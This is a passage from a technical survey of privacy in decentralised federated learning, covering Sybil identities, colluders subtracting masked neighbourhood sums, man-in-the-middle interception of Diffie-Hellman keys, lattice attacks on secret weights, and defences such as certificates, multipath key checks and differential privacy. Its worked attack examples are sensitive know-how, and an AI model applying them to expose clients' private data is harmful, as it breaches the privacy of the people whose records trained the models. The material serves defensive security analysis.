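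The simulation and the proof both count masks, but neither covers colluders who subtract one sum from another. Suppose s = 2 and two colluders, A and B, share three honest neighbours, whose values for some parameter are 30, 25 and 8. A has one more neighbour, the victim, and all four clients have selected the parameter. Every value A receives carries three masks and every value B receives carries two, so the protocol allows all the messages. A's sum is 75 and B's is 63, so the victim's value is 12. The two colluders have learned an exact value, although s = 2 should protect against two. In a random network like the simulated ones, two colluders would rarely have such similar neighbourhoods, but an attacker that chooses its links can arrange them.

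If an attacker can create as many identities as it likes, no minimum number of masks, s, is high enough. A client can share masks only with the receiver's other neighbours, so at degree 6, s can't be higher than 5. An attacker that controls the receiver and its five neighbours other than the victim shares all five of the victim's masks, so it can remove them even though the update meets the requirement.

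Random placement doesn't change this if the attacker can keep adding identities. Suppose the simulation's 85 honest clients stay, the attacker goes from 15 identities to 85, and everyone still has 25 random neighbours. Each attacker identity then has about 12 accomplices among its neighbours, and nearly half have 13 or more, so s = 13 no longer protects the network. Biswas and colleagues don't claim that it would, because they designed CESAR for permissioned networks with verifiable identities and for attackers that follow the protocol.

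### Admission by an authority

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The authority must ensure that each participant gets exactly one certificate, but Douceur gives no method for doing so. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check, which is costly and can become a bottleneck in a large system. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

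*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) takes this approach. An attacker can create any number of key pairs and blockchain accounts, but a registry rejects them. The system is meant to stop fake clients from influencing the model, and the paper suggests adding secure aggregation separately for privacy.

An admission authority brings back a central party, though one with less power than a server. It acts when a client joins, and it doesn't have to see the updates or take part in the rounds. This is a minor drawback for a group of hospitals with contracts and known staff. However, the authority could still admit fake clients of its own. Since subtraction takes only two identities, an attacker that is already a legitimate member needs only one false certificate.

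Real members can also collude, as Gilbert points out, and no identity check can detect that. In the 2017 protocol, 333 of 1,000 verified clients cannot expose anyone else, even if they help a malicious server. With neighbourhood sums, two verified clients that choose their own links can expose another. Decentralised networks therefore need to control their members' positions as well as their identities.

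### Computation and deposits

Open networks can instead make identities harder to obtain. *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers* (Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues, 2022) mentions Bitcoin, which requires participants to perform computation, called proof of work. Bitcoin's security relies on assumptions about how much computing power an attacker has. Douceur's ratio of resources applies here too. An attacker on a currency like Bitcoin needs a large share of the whole network's computing power, whereas an attacker on neighbourhood sums needs the resources of two to six ordinary clients. Requiring enough computation to deter such an attacker would exclude most honest phones, which would have to keep solving puzzles even when nobody was attacking.

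A rich attacker can also afford more financial deposits, or stakes. Networks that require deposits can discourage cheating by confiscating them, but only if someone can prove that a participant cheated. An attacker that subtracts two correct sums breaks no rule that the other clients can check, so it would get its deposits back.

### Trusted neighbours

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that clients link only to clients they trust. This would stop both attacks on neighbourhood sums, because only a client's neighbours receive sums that contain its update. But the client has to judge every neighbour correctly, since a single dishonest one can be the receiver in either attack.

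Automatic substitutes for personal trust are weaker. Software can search the network's graph for suspicious clusters of identities, but Kumar and colleagues note that this requires a view of the whole network, which many real systems don't have. They add that checking where internet addresses are located is unreliable, because addresses are easy to fake.

GossipSub, a protocol that blockchains use to pass messages between computers, has each participant score its neighbours' behaviour and drop those whose score becomes negative. Kumar and colleagues built a formal model of it to test whether the scores work. With the settings that Ethereum used in 2022, attackers could keep positive scores while indefinitely refusing to forward messages, in a network of any size or shape. The Ethereum Foundation began working on a fix. The settings of Filecoin, another blockchain, penalised this behaviour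 but impaired important functions of the protocol.

Even a perfect way of scoring neighbours wouldn't expose an attacker that only collects sums, because such an attacker can otherwise behave well. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) proposes looking for Sybils by the similarity of their models, but clients can't do this if masks hide the models.

### Random neighbours

If the network assigns neighbours at random, an attacker can no longer place its identities around a victim. Subtraction becomes very unlikely in a large, sparse network, because two of the attacker's identities would need to get almost the same neighbours by chance. Surrounding also becomes unlikely, but it remains possible. Suppose the attacker controls 100 of 1,000 clients, each with six neighbours. The probability that a given one of its identities has exactly five accomplices among its neighbours,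 and so can read the sixth neighbour's update, is about 1 in 21,000. If the clients get new neighbours every round, the attacker can expect to read about 47 updates in 10,000 rounds. If the neighbours stay the same, the attacker probably reads nothing, but if it does succeed, it can read the same client's update in every round.

If the attacker controls 500 of the 1,000 clients, it can read about 46 updates per round. With random assignment, the number of updates it can read therefore depends on its share of all identities, not just on how many it has. Random assignment still needs a limit on how many identities one person can have.

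Someone also has to assign clients to positions in the graph, and a malicious central orchestrator could give itself the best ones. Biswas and colleagues assume a peer-sampling service that generates the graph. The clients could instead follow a public rule that derives each client's position from its key, but then an attacker could generate new keys until one gave it the position it wanted. With 1,000 positions, that would take about 1,000 attempts, which is trivial for a computer. To prevent this, the clients could close registration and then assign positions using a random number that nobody can influence. Honest clients would also have to refuse any link that the draw did not produce.

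Choosing mask partners at random is easier than rearranging who averages with whom. With zero-sum offsets, an attacker has to control all of a client's partners to isolate it. If half of all identities are fake, six random partners are all fake in about 1.6 per cent of cases, but twenty are all fake in only about one case in a million. Extra partners add little communication, since the clients exchange only short seeds. Every client also receives the same total, so the attacker has no second sum to subtract unless it can fake a dropout. Bonawitz and colleagues warn that a malicious server that knows who shares masks with whom could similarly declare a victim's partners missing. Zero-sum offsets still need long averaging in a sparse network.

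## Can someone intercept the keys that two clients agree on?

Yes, and the attacker needs only one identity, whereas an attack that subtracts one sum from another needs two. The Diffie-Hellman method hides a key from anyone who only reads the messages, but it doesn't let either side check who sent them. An attacker on the path between two clients can therefore carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, agreeing on a separate key with each client while each believes it has agreed with the other. Removing the server removes the party best placed to do this, but often leaves another client on the path between the two.

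### When the server carries the keys

In the 2017 protocol, the server relays every key message. The honest-but-curious version doesn't use signatures, because a server that follows the protocol passes on the public keys unchanged.

In the version for a malicious server, each client uses its key from the public-key infrastructure to sign the Diffie-Hellman public keys it sends, and a client that receives a bad signature stops. The server can then withhold messages between clients but can't forge or change them. Bonawitz and colleagues also describe a weaker alternative, in which the server has to be honest only once, when it forwards the public keys. The clients then have private channels that the server can't break into later.

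Signatures don't help against fake clients that the server itself has registered, as Gilbert points out.

### When the receiver carries the keys

With masked neighbourhood sums, the clients that need to share a mask are neighbours of the same receiver, and they have to keep the mask secret from that receiver. Unless two such clients have a direct link, their shortest path runs through the receiver. In a large torus, no two neighbours of a client are linked. In a random network of 48 clients with six neighbours each, the size on which Biswas and colleagues tested CESAR, only about 11 per cent of such pairs would be linked.

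In the method described in *Enforcing Privacy in Distributed Learning with Performance Guarantees* (2023), a receiver's neighbours use Diffie-Hellman to agree on cancelling noise. The neighbours may have no links to one another, so all their messages go through the receiver. The receiver learns nothing about the noise if it only reads these messages, but it can learn all of it by replacing them, unless the clients can check the keys.

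The ring of five clients with updates 12, 30, 25, 40 and 8 shows how someone can intercept the keys. The example follows from the rules of Diffie-Hellman and masking, not from an experiment. Client 2 should learn only the sum of the updates of clients 1 and 3, which is 37. Everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11, as before.

1. Client 1 picks the secret exponent 3 and sends 2³ = 8 to client 3 by way of client 2.
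2. Client 2 keeps the 8. It picks its own exponent, 6, and calculates 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 11. It sends the 9 to client 3 in client 1's name.
3. Client 3 picks 4 and replies with 5. Client 2 keeps that too, and sends the 9 to client 1 in client 3's name.
4. Client 1 calculates 9³ = 729 and gets the key 3. Client 3 calculates 9⁴ = 6,561 and gets the key 5.
5. Client 2 calculates 8⁶ = 262,144, which also leaves 3, and 5⁶ = 15,625, which also leaves 5.

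Without interference, clients 1 and 3 would both have arrived at the key 4. Now each shares a key with client 2 instead. Suppose the pseudorandom generator turns the key 3 into the mask 71 and the key 5 into the mask 26. Client 1 sends 12 + 71 = 83, and client 3 sends 25 − 26, which wraps to 99. Client 2 removes the masks, reads 12 and 25, and adds them to get 37, the sum it was entitled to. It then carries on training, and nobody notices because no other client uses these masks.

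A server for 1,000 clients is on the path of all 499,500 possible key exchanges. A receiver with six neighbours is on the path of at most 15, but every client is a receiver. *UnlinkableDFL* says that decentralised learning in general moves privacy risks to the exchanges between clients rather than removing them, and this applies to key agreement too.

### What limits the receiver

The receiver can read an update only if it knows every mask on it. Suppose the receiver's neighbours are clients 1, 2 and 3, which hold 12, 30 and 25. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 45 over a direct link, but both must go through the receiver to reach client 3. The receiver can then learn both masks on client 3's update and read its value, 25. After removing the masks it knows from the other two updates, it is left with 57 and 85, from which it can learn only that the two updates sum to 42. In the random network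 of 48 clients, a given neighbour has no direct link to any of the receiver's other five neighbours in about 55 per cent of cases. If clients could talk only over the averaging links and didn't check keys, a malicious receiver could read more than half of its neighbours' updates.

Interception can also corrupt another client's sum. In a ring of four, clients 1 and 3 have two common neighbours, clients 2 and 4, and use one mask for both. If client 2 swaps the keys as above, client 4 receives 83 and 99, which add up to 82 after wrapping instead of 37. Client 4 can see that its model is damaged, but it can't tell who is responsible. Interception leaves no such sign if clients 1 and 3 send each other random seeds over an encrypted channel, as in CESAR, because an attacker who has broken into the channel can read the seeds and pass them on unchanged, so all the masks still cancel.

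Zero-sum offsets largely avoid the problem, because neighbours exchange the random numbers directly and no other client relays them. The problem returns if clients choose random partners across the network, as a defence against fake identities, and have to reach those partners through other clients.

Even a direct link crosses someone else's equipment, such as a Wi-Fi access point or an internet provider's router. No client has to relay keys in the pairwise-masking protocol of Ghavamipour and colleagues, but Diffie-Hellman alone would not protect the clients from a provider that replaces their messages.

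### What each protocol takes for granted

| Protocol | Source of the keys | Protection against interception |
|---|---|---|
| Server protocol, malicious version | Diffie-Hellman, relayed by the server | Signing keys from a trusted third party |
| CESAR | Seeds that clients with a common neighbour send each other | Encrypted channels and verifiable identities, both assumed |
| Fully connected scheme | Key dealer | Private delivery before the round, assumed |
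| Regular-graph scheme (ring, prism, fully connected) | Key dealer | Private delivery, assumed |
| Ring scheme with pairwise keys | Any two clients set up a key beforehand, for example by Diffie-Hellman | None specified; all clients follow the protocol |

Biswas and colleagues suggest TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, for CESAR's encrypted channels. TLS normally relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a certain name. Someone has to issue these certificates, and in a permissioned network, whoever admits the members can do so.

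A client also needs to know that the key's owner is really the receiver's neighbour. If a receiver falsely names an accomplice as its other neighbour, the accomplice's key will pass every check of whose key it is. In CESAR, clients have to trust the peer-sampling service to tell them which clients are neighbours.

Zhang and colleagues point out that, in the ring scheme, the links used for setting up keys need not match those used for averaging. With a fixed ring, each pair sets up its key only once, so even careful checks add little work. If neighbours change during training, new pairs must keep setting up keys, and 100 clients may eventually need a key for each of the 4,950 possible pairs.

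### Key dealers are central parties too

A dealer removes the need for clients to agree on keys, but it knows every key. In the fully connected example with three clients, the keys were 45, 81 and 74 and the messages were 57, 11 and 99. Anyone with both lists can subtract the keys from the messages, modulo 100, to get the updates 12, 30 and 25. The dealer doesn't receive the messages, but every client receives those of all the others. A dealer that colludes with one client can therefore read every update, as a server could if there were no masks.

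Li and colleagues call such a dealer a standard assumption in information-theoretic work. It can prepare the keys in advance and need not be online during training, which makes it a smaller target than a server. But each round uses up a key as long as the model. For a model with 270,000 four-byte parameters, that comes to about 11 GB per client over 10,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues use pairwise keys in the ring instead, because a dealer is a single point of failure and distributing its keys adds traffic. Their earlier paper on fully connected networks notes that groups of clients can also generate shared keys by interactive agreement. Both alternatives bring back the risk of interception.

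Several dealers are safer than one. Suppose a second dealer gives the three clients 10, 20 and 70, which also sum to zero modulo 100. Each client adds its two keys, which gives 55, 1 and 44 after wrapping. These combined keys still cancel, and neither dealer knows any of them. This doubles the key traffic. The method fails if both dealers collude, and either dealer can ruin the result by handing out keys that don't sum to zero, though that dealer learns nothing by doing so. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which describes a server-based system with one trusted key centre, proposes a related remedy in which independent parties jointly generate and hold the key material.

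Each dealer also needs a private channel to every client, and each client must know that the dealer is at the other end. With 100 clients, that means securing 100 channels per dealer instead of up to 4,950 between pairs of clients, but someone could still intercept any of them.

### Server-based systems still need honest registration

If client 3 already knows client 1's public signature key, the attack on the ring fails, because client 1 signs its 8 and client 2 can't forge client 1's signature on the 9. One long-term signing key per client is enough, since it can sign new Diffie-Hellman keys in every round. Signatures are tiny compared with a model, so the difficult part is learning the right public signature keys.

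Recent server-based systems still need this step. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) describes a system in which hospitals train a model on recordings of brain activity. In the version for a malicious server, the server has to commit to one list of public keys. It hashes the keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. With each key, a hospital receives the few hashes it needs to recalculate the final one, so the server can't show different keys to different hospitals without failing the check. But the check can't detect a false key that was already on the list when the server committed to it, so Rajabi and Toorani assume that the keys are initially generated and registered honestly.

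*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) goes further by having a sealed part of the server's processor perform the aggregation and randomly chosen clients audit it. The clients still rely on a trusted public-key infrastructure. They send it a hash of the list of participants, and it confirms that the list is long enough and that at most a certain share of the clients on it are malicious. This limits how often clients need the infrastructure, but it must know whether the share of malicious clients is within the limit, which it can't learn by checking identities.

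Takagi and Hasegawa also describe a man-in-the-middle attack on trusted hardware. In the Cuckoo attack, an attacker makes a sealed processor that needs a separate security chip communicate with the attacker's chip on another machine. Hardware that protects a computation therefore still needs to verify which device it is communicating with.

### Checking keys without a single authority

The alternatives below spread trust among several parties or paths. The assessments are based on how each method works, because none of the methods was tested with the protocols above.

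Clients could accept a key only if at least two of three independent authorities have certified it. One dishonest authority then can't forge a client's key, and one offline authority can't block new members. Every authority has to check each member's identity separately, which is practical for ten hospitals but not for a million phones. The method fails if two authorities collude or one organisation secretly controls two of them. If one certificate were enough, as it is for web browsers, each additional authority would make forgery easier.

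**Public key logs.** All keys could go into a public list that its operator can add to but not otherwise change. If client 2 registered a key in client 1's name, client 1 would see the false entry when it checked the list. With a Merkle tree, proving that a key is on a list of 1,000 takes ten hashes, or about 320 bytes. But the list only makes forgeries detectable, and client 1 may check it too late to protect its update. A waiting period before new keys become valid would help, but it would delay every newcomer. The operator could also show client 1 a clean list and client 3 the forged one. To rule this out, clients have to compare the root hashes of their lists over a channel that the operator doesn't control.

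Two administrators can check for interception by reading each other a short code calculated from their keys, over the telephone or at a meeting. This needs no authority. In a ring of 100 clients, where each has two partners for its masks, it takes 100 comparisons. With six neighbours per client, each has up to 30 partners, and the total rises to as many as 1,500. It is easier for everyone to compare one code for the complete list of keys, which also covers later changes of neighbours. They must check the list again whenever a member joins or replaces a key. The code mustn't be too short, since an attacker could find a key that matches a given six-digit code after about a million attempts. The method suits small groups of institutions, and fails if people skip the comparison or can't recognise the person they are talking to.

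Clients can detect a changed key by sending it along several independent paths. In the ring, client 1 can send its key, 8, to client 3 through client 2 and also through clients 5 and 4. If client 2 changes its copy to 9, client 3 receives two different numbers and stops. It can't tell which is right, because that takes a majority of honest paths. With f dishonest clients, detecting a false key takes f + 1 paths with no intermediate client in common, and identifying the true key takes 2f + 1. A client with six neighbours has at most six such paths, so it can detect interference by up to five dishonest clients and correct for up to two.

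Keys are short, so sending extra copies adds little traffic. But a longer path is more likely to include an accomplice. In a ring of 100 clients, client 2 sits between clients 1 and 3, and the other path between them passes through 97 clients. Client 2 needs only one of those 97 as an accomplice. If 5 per cent of clients, chosen at random, would help client 2, the chance that all 97 are honest is less than 1 per cent. An attacker can also use fake identities to occupy several paths at once.

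The two clients can also use the paths to split a secret. If client 1 wants to share the mask 45, it can send 70 through client 2 and 75 the other way, since 70 + 75 wraps to 45. Client 2 sees only the 70, which reveals nothing about the mask. If client 2 changes the 70, the masks no longer cancel, so it spoils its own sum and still doesn't learn client 1's update. Therefore f + 1 paths are enough for secrecy, even against clients that change messages, as long as the links between direct neighbours are private.

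No method of checking keys stops an attacker from blocking them. *RESIST* (2025) studies a different man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker alters unmasked models in transit. Two clients with a verified shared key can detect such changes by attaching to each message a code that only they can calculate. But an attacker that controls enough links can still cut a client off from the rest of the network.

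Checking identities also reduces anonymity. Diffie-Hellman doesn't require clients to identify themselves, but *When Topology Betrays Privacy* notes that certificates tying keys to identities usually reveal a client's identity to the other side. This hardly matters for hospitals with a joint contract, but in an open network, a client may have to identify itself to the neighbours it wants to hide its update from.

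## What do the sums reveal when the masks work?

If all clients have verified identities, all keys are sound and every mask cancels, each client learns only the sum of its neighbours' updates. The security proofs guarantee no more than this, and an attacker can sometimes infer a lot from the sums.

### Every sum is an equation

A neighbourhood sum is a linear equation whose unknowns are the neighbours' updates. One equation can't determine several unknowns, but colluding clients can combine their equations when their neighbourhoods overlap. In the simplest case, they subtract two sums that differ by a single client, which leaves that client's update. Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2023), in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, showed that colluders can reconstruct updates even if none of their neighbourhoods contains another.

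Suppose that clients 1 to 4 hold the values 12, 30, 25 and 40, and three colluders receive these sums:

| Colluder | Neighbours | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clients 1, 2 and 3 | 67 |
| B | Clients 1, 2 and 4 | 82 |
| C | Clients 3 and 4 | 65 |

A's sum plus C's minus B's is 50, which is twice client 3's value, so that value is 25. Client 4's value is then 65 − 25 = 40. The values of clients 1 and 2 stay hidden, since the colluders know only that they add up to 42. Dekker and colleagues prove that row reduction, the standard method for solving systems of equations, finds every value that a set of sums exposes.

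A single client whose neighbours never change can't isolate a neighbour's value in this way, however many sums it collects, because every sum includes all its neighbours. But this proof doesn't rule out learning relations between values. If client 1 is the only neighbour to update between two of A's sums, and A's total rises from 67 to 70, A learns that client 1's value rose by 3. In training, a change like this includes the client's latest gradient.

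Repeated sums help colluders when clients train at different times, because a neighbour that hasn't trained since the last sum contributes the same unknown again. In synchronous D-PSGD, every client's update changes every round, so colluders can only combine exact equations from the same round.

Dekker and colleagues tested the attack on random arrangements of three colluders and 15 honest neighbours, in which clients woke up at random times. The colluders could recover at least one neighbour's value in 11.0 per cent of the arrangements, taking 8.8 rounds on average. The success rate depends only on the colluders' own neighbourhoods, so a larger network is no safer. However, the simulation gave all arrangements equal weight, including some that would be rare in a real network, so 11 per cent isn't an estimate of the risk in practice.

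The network's shape matters because colluders can cancel unknowns only if their neighbourhoods overlap in a loop. Dekker and colleagues prove that k colluders can't recover any value exactly if the network's shortest cycle has more than 2k links. A torus contains cycles of four links, so the theorem guarantees safety only against a single curious client. The theorem also assumes that no colluder has exactly one honest neighbour. A ring of 100 clients has a single cycle of 100 links, which is long enough for 49 colluders, but the theorem doesn't apply if two colluders are adjacent, because each then has exactly one honest neighbour.

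Removing short cycles also makes averaging slower. In simulations with 50 clients, Dekker and colleagues deleted links until no cycle shorter than a chosen length remained. With a shortest cycle of 25 links, which protects against 12 colluders, the clients needed many more rounds to agree on an average. Dekker and colleagues knew of no way for clients to lengthen the cycles themselves without a lot of communication. If clients change neighbours during training, each new set of neighbours counts as an additional colluder.

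### When the colluders don't know the weights

Row reduction requires the colluders to know how much weight each neighbour has in each sum. They know this if every client takes a plain average, but a protocol can give neighbours unequal weights and keep the weights secret. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* presents an attack for this harder case that lets honest-but-curious colluders work out both the weights and the updates.

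Each colluder first subtracts its own contribution and those of the other colluders, whose models and weights it knows. If only one honest neighbour remains, the colluder can recover that client's update immediately, because the weights add up to one, which gives the missing one. Otherwise, the colluders multiply everything by the weights' common denominator, which turns the weights into small whole numbers.

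Suppose that three colluders are left with two honest neighbours. Client 1's first two parameters are 12 and 25, and client 2's are 30 and 7. The colluders see only the last two columns of this table:

| Colluder | Client 1's weight | Client 2's weight | Total, parameter 1 | Total, parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 72 | 39 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 54 | 57 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 42 | 32 |

They then proceed as follows:

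1. **Find combinations that cancel.** A's total plus B's equals three times C's for both parameters. With thousands of parameters, this can't be a coincidence, so it must come from the weights. If a, b and c are the weights that A, B and C give to the same client, then a + b = 3c.
2. **List the possible weights.** The whole-number solutions of this equation form a lattice, which is the set of all points that can be reached by adding and subtracting whole copies of a few vectors, like the crossings of a grid. Here, two such vectors are (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The true weights are small and never negative, so they are among the lattice's short vectors. The candidates are (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (3, 0, 1).
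3. **Discard what doesn't fit.** The colluders know that their weights for the two clients add up to 3, 3 and 2. Two pairs of candidates match, (1, 2, 1) with (2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1) with (3, 0, 1). If the colluders know that both clients are neighbours of all three of them, no weight can be zero, and only the first pair remains.
4. **Solve the equations.** C's total gives x₁ + x₂ = 42 and A's gives x₁ + 2x₂ = 72, so the values are 12 and 30.

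The wrong pair would have given 18 and 24. The colluders also can't tell which of the two clients holds the 12, because swapping the clients would produce the same totals.

With more clients, finding short vectors becomes difficult, so the colluders use the lattice reduction algorithms LLL and BKZ. Nguyen and Stern introduced this approach in 1999 for the hidden subset sum problem, in which every weight is 0 or 1. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of honest clients, but the colluders seldom face many at once. Once they ignore uninformative links, even random networks of 100 or 200 clients usually split into separate groups of ten or fewer. The same happened in ring-like networks and in networks with a few highly connected clients.

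### Which networks are vulnerable

To recover all the honest clients' updates in a group, colluders need at least as many independent sums as there are honest clients. In a fully connected network with equal weights, every colluder obtains the same sum of the honest clients' updates, so additional colluders learn nothing new. Sparse networks with uneven neighbourhoods are more exposed because colluders obtain different sums.

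In simulated random networks, the share of honest clients safe from the attack fell steeply when between 40 and 60 per cent of all clients colluded. So if colluders are scattered at random, the attack usually needs a very large share of the clients. Attackers who can choose their links need far fewer, as the subtraction attack with two identities shows.

*When Topology Betrays Privacy* reports these results for groups that met the condition, with an average of four links per client and 100 trials per row:

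| Colluders | Honest clients | True weights among the candidates | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 98% of trials | 1,497 |
| 7 | 3 | 92% | 88 |
| 8 | 2 | 100% | 18 |
| 14 | 6 | 72% | 4,053 |
| 16 | 4 | 97% | 328 |

Even when the true weights are among the candidates, the colluders can't always identify them. Six colluders who knew their neighbours' identities could narrow the candidates down to a single solution in only one of ten groups, while seven colluders could do so in seven of ten. Without any information about their neighbours, six colluders were left with between about 22,000 and 11.6 million possible solutions. Hiding identities would therefore help, but clients usually need to know one another to agree on pairwise masks.

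To test what attackers could do with the recovered updates, the same work trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs, purchase records and tweets, with one example per batch. The correct solution reproduced the gradients almost perfectly, and some wrong solutions still gave recognisable pictures. The tweet model was simple enough that its numerical input could be recovered exactly, but converting this back into words lost some of the text, and one of the four tweets came back word for word. In a separate test on images with batches of up to eight, gradient inversion worked about as well on the recovered updates as on unmasked ones. So once the colluders have solved for an update, the masks no longer protect it, but reconstructing data from it is still about as hard as it would be without masks.

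The attack gives exact gradients only in the first round. In later rounds, the colluders can recover the honest clients' models after training but not before it. Those models would still be useful for membership inference.

Rounding errors are a weak defence. When the sums were cut to eight decimal places, a modified attack recovered all the true weights on all three datasets. With four decimal places, it recovered at most half. However, masking with modular arithmetic requires whole numbers, so each client rounds its update before masking, and the masked sum adds no further rounding error. The attack can therefore treat the rounded updates as exact.

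Random noise can stop the attack, but only if each sum has separate noise, which makes the equations inconsistent. The modified attack then found only 25 to 50 per cent of the true weights, too few to complete the attack. If each client instead adds noise once to its own update, the same noisy update appears in every sum and the equations still hold. The colluders can then recover the noisy update, and only the noise protects the data. In a decentralised network, the receiver of a sum may be the attacker, so the senders would have to supply the separate noise, for example by adding different noise to the copy for each receiver.

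### How much a single sum gives away

A single sum can also leak information on its own. Biswas and colleagues measured this with 32 clients, each with five neighbours and an uneven share of CIFAR-10. At the end of every epoch, each client picked one neighbour as its victim and ran membership inference on that neighbour's model. It then averaged in the other neighbours' models one at a time, repeating the attack after each. This imitates a receiver that colludes with some of its neighbours to isolate the sum of the remaining neighbours' models.

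The attack's score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen other record. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between the victim's model alone and the average of all five, the score fell by:

- 0.24 when clients shared complete models
- 0.17 when they selected 30 per cent of the parameters with TopK
- 0.11 when they shared a random 30 per cent

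Averaging reduced leakage less for sparsified models because a sparsified model already leaks less than a complete one. Partial sums leaked less than a single model but more than the full average, and adding just one other model reduced leakage sharply. The attacker used the victim's entire training set to run the test, so the scores are an upper limit for this kind of attack.

A sum over more clients leaks less about each one, but neighbourhoods in decentralised learning are small. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured this effect in federated learning with a server, for sums over 2 to 50 clients. They trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information between one client's update and the sum. With more than 20 clients, the sum revealed less than 5 per cent of the information in a batch of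 32 CIFAR-10 images, and less than 2 per cent for MNIST. They also proved an upper bound on the leakage that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of clients.

The formula behind Ji and colleagues' figures, which also appears in Elkordy and colleagues' limit, implies that a sum over 20 clients reveals 0.037 bits about each number in one client's update. A sum over six reveals 0.13 bits and a sum over five 0.16 bits, about four times as much. If the 5 per cent measured for CIFAR-10 grows by the same factor, a sum over five or six neighbours could reveal up to about a fifth of the information in a batch in each round. This extrapolation is rough because the formula assumes that the clients' data are alike, and D-PSGD clients exchange models rather than gradients.

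Three further results from Elkordy and colleagues are unfavourable to small neighbourhoods:

- Colluders and dropouts count as absent, so with one colluding neighbour, a sum over five protects like a sum over four.
- Smaller batches leak more. With about 20 clients, the share of a CIFAR-10 batch that leaked rose from under 1 per cent for batches of 256 pictures to about 12 per cent for batches of 16. Biswas and colleagues used batches of eight in their CIFAR-10 tests.
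- Leakage accumulates in proportion to the number of rounds. A federated server can choose different clients each round, so that each client takes part less often. In D-PSGD, a client's update normally goes into its neighbours' sums in every round.

### Adding noise to masked sums

Differential privacy, which the permanent noise in GOPA provides, limits what any result can reveal, including a correct sum. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DPDL*, give the formal definition. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

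P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

Suppose a result has a probability of 1 per cent without a patient's record. With ε = 1, adding the record can raise the probability to at most about 2.7 per cent, plus a usually tiny δ. Someone who sees the result can therefore learn little about whether the patient was included. This holds even if the attacker has extra information, whereas Dekker and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the colluders know nothing beyond their sums.

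To make training differentially private, a client first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, so that no single record can have a large effect. It then adds normally distributed noise. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 times the largest change that one record can cause. Every parameter needs its own noise, so in a model with 270,000 parameters the noise vector would be about 2,500 times as long as one clipped gradient. Training can work only because the noise averages out over large batches, many clients and many rounds, and the loss of accuracy can still be large.

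Masks reduce the amount of noise that clients need to add. Suppose that a sum needs noise with a standard deviation of s to protect any one client. Without masks, the receiver sees each update separately, so each of six neighbours has to add that much noise to its own update, and the total is √6 × s, or about 2.4s. With masks, the receiver sees only the sum, so each neighbour can add 0.41s, and the total is s. For a server that adds up 1,000 updates, masks reduce the total noise by a factor of 32 instead of 2.4, so small neighbourhoods benefit much less. If two of the six neighbours collude with the receiver, they can subtract their own noise, which leaves 0.82s, so the honest clients have to add more.

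### Noise that spreads through the network

*Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) uses noise without masks. Each client adds independent noise to its value once, then repeatedly averages with its neighbours. The noise doesn't cancel between neighbours. A direct neighbour sees the client's noisy value on its own, but distant clients see it only after it has mixed with the values and noise of many others. Cyffers and colleagues therefore give each pair of clients its own ε, which tends to fall with the distance between them. On Facebook friendship networks, a member's data leaked very little outside the member's community.

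How much accuracy this costs depends on the topology. At the same average privacy loss over all pairs, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the squared error for 10,000 clients compares as follows with that of a trusted server that adds the noise itself:

| Method | Squared error relative to a trusted server |
|---|---|
| Noise that protects each value from everybody | 10,000 times |
| Muffliato on a ring | 10,000 times |
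| Muffliato on a torus | 100 times |
| Muffliato on an expander, a sparse graph that mixes quickly | about the same |

Cyffers and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on housing data with 2,000 and 4,000 clients, drawing a new random graph after every gradient step. It was about as accurate as one trained through a trusted server that combined equally noisy updates. Because both systems used noise, the comparison doesn't show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

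The average hides the clients who are worst off, because mixing doesn't protect a client from its direct neighbours. Masks would help by hiding individual noisy values from these neighbours, although the clients would need fresh masks for every averaging step. GOPA and DECOR are a compromise between masks and independent noise, because only part of their noise cancels.

Yuan and colleagues designed DPDL for clients with different kinds of data. These clients' gradients disagree even before noise is added, which makes noisy training harder. Each client sends its model to its neighbours. Each neighbour calculates the gradient of that model on its own data, clips it, adds noise and returns it. The client then adjusts each returned gradient according to how similar its direction is to that of the client's own gradient. Yuan and colleagues prove that, despite the noise, training speeds up in proportion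 to the number of clients. DPDL can't simply add masks to reduce the noise, because a client has to see each neighbour's gradient separately to compare it with its own.

### Splitting models instead of masking them

*Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2025) introduces Shatter, a system that uses neither masks nor noise. Each client runs several virtual clients, each of which sends out one chunk of the client's model. Other clients therefore don't receive the complete model and can't see which client a chunk came from. When every client ran 16 virtual clients, three standard privacy attacks became infeasible, and the models were somewhat better than with standard decentralised learning.

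Shatter doesn't rely on masks cancelling, so it avoids the problem of leftover masks. But the chunks are readable. In the keyboard model described earlier, a chunk could show that somebody typed a certain word, even if it doesn't show who. The protection also depends on keeping the link between a client and its virtual clients secret. An observer who can trace the virtual clients to one internet address could put the chunks back together, and an attacker with many identities would collect more chunks.

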